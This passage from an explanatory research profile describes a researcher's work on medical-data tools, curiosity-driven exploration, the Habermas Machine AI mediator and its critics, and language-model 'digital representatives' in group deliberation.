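HyperImpute has the clearest record of continued use as software. TemporAI relies on it to fill in missing data. Ecosyste.ms' *hyperimpute* page shows 2,056 downloads in a month and three other packages that depend on it, although the latest release was then about two years old. Downloads include automated installations and repeat users, so the count does not measure how many people or hospitals use HyperImpute. Packt's *TimeGAN for synthetic financial data*, a section of a chapter in a trading textbook, teaches readers to generate artificial price histories with TimeGAN.

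None of the four has comparable evidence of clinical use. All the medical experiments used stored records, and none of the papers reports a trial in which clinicians used the tools to treat patients. The van der Schaar Lab describes Clairvoyance as the product of years of research and "real-world testing", but names no hospital that has adopted it.

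## Exploration, group agreement and digital representatives at Google DeepMind

The Cambridge tools for medical records learn from data that someone else collected. As an intern at DeepMind, Jarrett worked on how a program can gather useful experience for itself. After joining the company, he began studying groups of people who disagree.

### Curiosity and noise

In some tasks a program must take many correct actions before it earns any reward, so it learns very little from trial and error at first. One remedy is to reward surprise. The program predicts the result of each action and gets a bigger reward for a bigger error, which draws it towards things it cannot yet predict. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) addresses a known trap called the "noisy TV", in which the errors never shrink. A program in front of a screen of random static can never predict the next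 picture, so it keeps collecting rewards by watching.

They explain their solution with a bet on a hidden die. Suppose the program bets on a six and measures surprise by squared error. Its best possible forecast, a one-in-six chance of winning, still leaves an average error of 0.14, however many bets it has seen. After a loss, it can deduce that the die showed another number, which made the loss certain. A program that knows the rules can therefore explain every result afterwards, even though it couldn't have predicted it.

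The method therefore rewards the program for reaching outcomes that it cannot explain in hindsight. One network takes the situation, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of numbers meant to capture the element of chance, such as the roll. A second network tries to reconstruct the outcome from the situation, the action and those numbers. If the numbers simply encoded the outcome ("lost"), the second network would make no errors and the curiosity reward would disappear. To prevent this, the researchers add a term that grows when the numbers reveal anything about the situation or the action. The roll reveals nothing about the bet because the die falls the same way whatever the bet, but "lost" does, because a bet on six loses more often than a bet on any even number.

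The researchers tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game set in a dungeon of many rooms, with the player's actions repeated at random. When curiosity was the only reward, the new method explored most of the rooms, while BYOL-Explore, the earlier method they had modified, made almost no progress. Without the randomness, the two did equally well, so the improvement seems to come from handling noise. Each result is based on three training runs.

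### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes an AI mediator that collects each person's views privately and then proposes a statement for the whole group. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

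Typically, five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) then drafts 16 possible group statements. The researchers had fine-tuned it on statements that earlier participants rated highly. A smaller reward model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.

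A voting rule called the Schulze method then picks the winner by comparing the drafts in pairs. Suppose there are only three drafts. Two members would rank them A, C, B, two would rank them B, C, A, and the fifth would rank them C, A, B. Only one person puts C first, but three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to B, so C wins.

The system does all this internally, then shows the members several statements chosen in this way. The members rank these themselves and write critiques of the top one. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the best original and the best revision. In the three main experiments, they chose the revision between 64 and 68 per cent of the time.

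The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and the comparison left out the critiques. A separate panel of 155 raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not detectably fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

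The researchers also measured agreement, defined as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. After deliberation the score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. In another experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their scores did not change, so seeing other views was not enough to increase agreement. A machine may not be necessary, however, because groups converged about as much in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement.

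Tessler and Bakker share first authorship, and Jarrett is third of the 12 authors. The paper credits him with methodology, visualization and writing the original draft. Nine colleagues share the methodology credit and two share the visualization credit. He is not credited with conceptualization or investigation, so nothing in the credits suggests that the project was his idea or that he ran the experiments.

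### Objections and further tests

In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg asked whether participants had trusted the system because it seemed objective. According to MINT Research's summary of their argument, *Letter in Science (2025)*, such trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method and the model's tuning. In *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, mattdpearce quotes Cohen and Kugelberg's point that different voting rules can turn the same inputs into very different collective choices. In the example of the three drafts, a rule that counted only first choices would have put C last.

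The researchers told participants that an algorithm wrote the statements, and none of their seven experiments tested the effect of that knowledge. Their results therefore cannot separate the effect of a statement's wording from the effect of its supposed neutrality. Participants converged after human-written statements won, but this suggests that perceived objectivity is not the whole explanation only if they could tell which statements a person had written.

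Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) present the voting rule as a strength of the design in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up that Jarrett did not co-author. Because voting is a separate step with known rules, designers can inspect and change it, for instance to give minorities more weight. Tessler and colleagues accept that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of the result, and call for tools that monitor whether the mediator is fair. A separate voting step makes the choice of rule visible, but somebody still has to make that choice, and the participants may not know it exists.

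*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. People who volunteer for an AI-mediated discussion may therefore trust the mediator more than the public does.

Other critics question the goal. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the design overemphasises agreement, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a related argument by a scholar named Volpe that Habermas himself did not make consensus the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and Bakker's team partly anticipated this criticism in the original paper, writing that a group statement can set out several views and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. But the system selects statements for predicted approval, so it will choose a frank account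 of a dispute only if the reward model predicts that people will like it. The team also acknowledged that private mediation loses non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships.

The researchers reproduced the main findings in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. No outside team appears to have replicated them. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) also compares AI, human and no mediation, but its task is settling a dispute rather than writing a statement about public policy. Its participants play sellers in a dispute with an AI buyer over matters such as a refund and a bad review.

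### What a representative has to get right

The Habermas Machine predicts how people will rank statements, but participants must still write their own opinions and critiques. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) asked in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* whether a language model could write a critique on someone's behalf. They call such a model a *digital representative*. Pîslar, joint first author with Jarrett, had earlier worked on BYOL-Explore.

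Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative need not be a digital clone, a model that writes exactly what the person would have written, with the same probability, in every situation. Suppose a woman supports a wealth tax but would write, "Fine, but don't set it so high that the rich leave." Her representative writes, "I agree, provided the rate is low enough to keep wealthy people here." If the mediator would respond to either critique with the same revised statement, the difference in wording doesn't affect the outcome.

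They also argue that matching people's words one step at a time can be too weak a requirement, because small errors may grow as a discussion continues. A critique that matches a person's except for a missing "don't" is very close as text but might reverse the group's conclusion. This problem applies only to imperfect copies, since the paper's proof implies that an exact clone would always lead to the same results as the person.

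Their alternative is to judge a representative by the outcome of the whole process:

R(π*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω*)], E[Q(ω̃)] )

Here π* is how the group's members behave, and π̃ is how the group behaves when models replace one or more of them. These lead to the final statements ω* and ω̃, respectively. Q gives each participant's score for a statement, E averages over chance, and L measures the difference between the two sets of scores. The mechanism, τ, turns contributions into a decision, and in this case it is the mediator. The maximum means that the representative is judged by the worst case among the mechanisms and scoring methods considered. The researchers call R "representativity", although a lower value is better and zero is perfect.

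Suppose the real critiques lead to a statement that three people would score 6, 5 and 3, and the representatives' critiques lead to one they would score 6, 4 and 3. If L is the average gap between the scores, the discrepancy is one third of a point. A statement that also scored 6, 5 and 3 would count as a perfect match, even if it recommended a different policy. Testing many kinds of score would reveal the difference, because some would depend on the policy itself, but the experiment used only predicted agreement.

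Inverse decision modelling is an attempt to infer what lies behind a person's choices. Under this definition of a digital representative, however, neither motives nor wording matter as long as the result is the same. An awkward consequence is that any text perfectly represents a person whom the mediator ignores.

### Training and testing the representatives

The data came from the Habermas Machine project and covered 1,662 discussions (called "episodes" in the paper) among 2,290 participants in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five. Jarrett and colleagues trained their models on 1,332 discussions and evaluated them on the other 330. No person or question appeared in both sets, so the evaluation tested how well the models represented people who were not in the training data.

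The researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to maximize the probability of the participants' real critiques. For each critique, the model received the question, the person's opinion on it, the group's draft statement and what the same person had written about other questions. In tests with the small model, this past writing helped far more than a demographic profile (including age, region and voting history) or a list of the person's positions, and adding demographics to it made little further difference.

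One participant supported a compulsory wealth tax but repeated an earlier warning that too severe a tax would drive the wealthy away. The large fine-tuned model generated almost the same critique. The small one generated only agreement and praise for how the draft captured the nuances, while the large model without fine-tuning generated a critique questioning whether the tax should exist. The participant's phrase "as I said earlier" suggests that the warning was already in the opinion the model received. If so, the model had to identify which part of that opinion still mattered, which is easier than working out a view the person had never expressed.

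Jarrett and colleagues then gave the mediator the models' critiques in place of either one person's critique or the whole group's. They used another model to predict how much the people who had been replaced would agree with the resulting statement. The predicted scores were significantly worse when the critiques came from models that had not been fine-tuned. With fine-tuned models, the scores fell little or not at all, even when every critique was artificial.

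In a second test, PaLM 2, a much larger Google language model, compared the statement based on artificial critiques with the one based on real critiques. The reference level was the result of comparing the latter statement with itself. When one critique was artificial, the small model without fine-tuning scored only 13 per cent below that level, and the other models did about as well. When all the critiques were artificial, the same small model scored 30 per cent below it, and the large fine-tuned model did notably better.

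The researchers suggest that replacing one critique mattered so little because the mediator tends to disregard outliers. This makes a single replacement a weak test of whether a model represents someone, particularly someone with unusual views, because a poor critique may do no harm if the mediator would have discounted the real one too. Replacing the whole group is a better test, and both fine-tuning and larger model size improved the results there.

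The main limitation is that a model predicted the participants' agreement with the new statements, and nobody asked the participants themselves. This model came from the same line of research as the mediator, so both could make the same mistakes about what people like. Jarrett and colleagues call for human validation. They also simulated only the critiques; people wrote the opinions that started each discussion. Although they define a good representative by outcomes, they trained the models to imitate text, and they suggest that later researchers train directly for equivalent outcomes.

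The results may also slightly overstate performance because the researchers used the 330 evaluation discussions to decide when to stop training and which background information to include.

### Simulation and delegation

Jarrett and colleagues write that they trained the models for simulation and are "not advocating for their deployment as substitutes for human accountability in decision-making". They want organisations to try out a decision process cheaply on simulated people before using it on real ones. They add that anyone who improves a process this way must still evaluate it with humans, because the representatives are not trained to be truthful or transparent and will reproduce the biases of the people they copy.

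In *Language Agents*, the model receives whatever the participant has already written. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in the later paper *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, treat how much a person tells their representative as a strategic choice, because explaining one's preferences takes effort. In their mathematical model, a representative with no information about its user starts from an average preference and moves towards the user's true preference as the user reveals more. The group's decision is the average of what the representatives express.

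Suppose Alice's preference is 80 on some scale, Bob's is 30, and the assumed average is 50. If both took part directly, the decision would be 55, which is 25 points from each of them. If Alice reveals enough to move her representative halfway, to 65, and Bob reveals nothing, the decision is 57.5, which is better for Alice and worse for Bob. This gives Bob a reason to reveal more, so people with conflicting preferences compete to inform their representatives. If Bob wanted roughly what Alice wants, he could rely on her effort instead. Chen and colleagues also show that representatives never reduce the group's total loss from decisions its members dislike, although they may save enough effort to be worthwhile. The model reduces each person to a single number and contains no data from real users.

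Other researchers have extended the idea beyond individuals. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) is a thesis on "digital twins" that represent citizens' political preferences. It also considers how a model could represent a political organisation while still reflecting the differences among its members.

In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) put digital representatives into public use. They describe *Language Agents* as the closest earlier work, and Michiel Bakker is an author of both papers. On their website, an AI agent interviews a user, keeps notes on the user's views, and can then join discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion, ranks proposed group statements and may propose one itself. When Low and colleagues wrote the paper, the site had 159 agents and had held 140 discussions.

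An agent working alone must respond to the group and also write the opinion, a step Jarrett and colleagues had left for later. The agents' opinions tended to resemble one another. Their similarity averaged 0.745 out of a maximum of 1 when the agents wrote without consulting the user, and 0.649 when they wrote after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user did not make the opinions more distinctive, whereas in Jarrett and colleagues' experiment a person's past writing had improved the imitation.

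The two findings are compatible. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned their models to imitate individuals and always supplied the person's opinion on the question under discussion, while Habermolt's agents had to infer an opinion from general notes. The comparison on the site is rough, since it includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may differ from those who don't. Similar opinions may still be accurate, but agents that fall back on a model's usual answer would produce this pattern.

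Users could correct anything an agent wrote for them, and the site emailed them weekly with an invitation to check. Of the 91 people for whom the site's own agents had submitted an opinion, only eight revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what the agents wrote, but Low and colleagues could not tell how many had checked.
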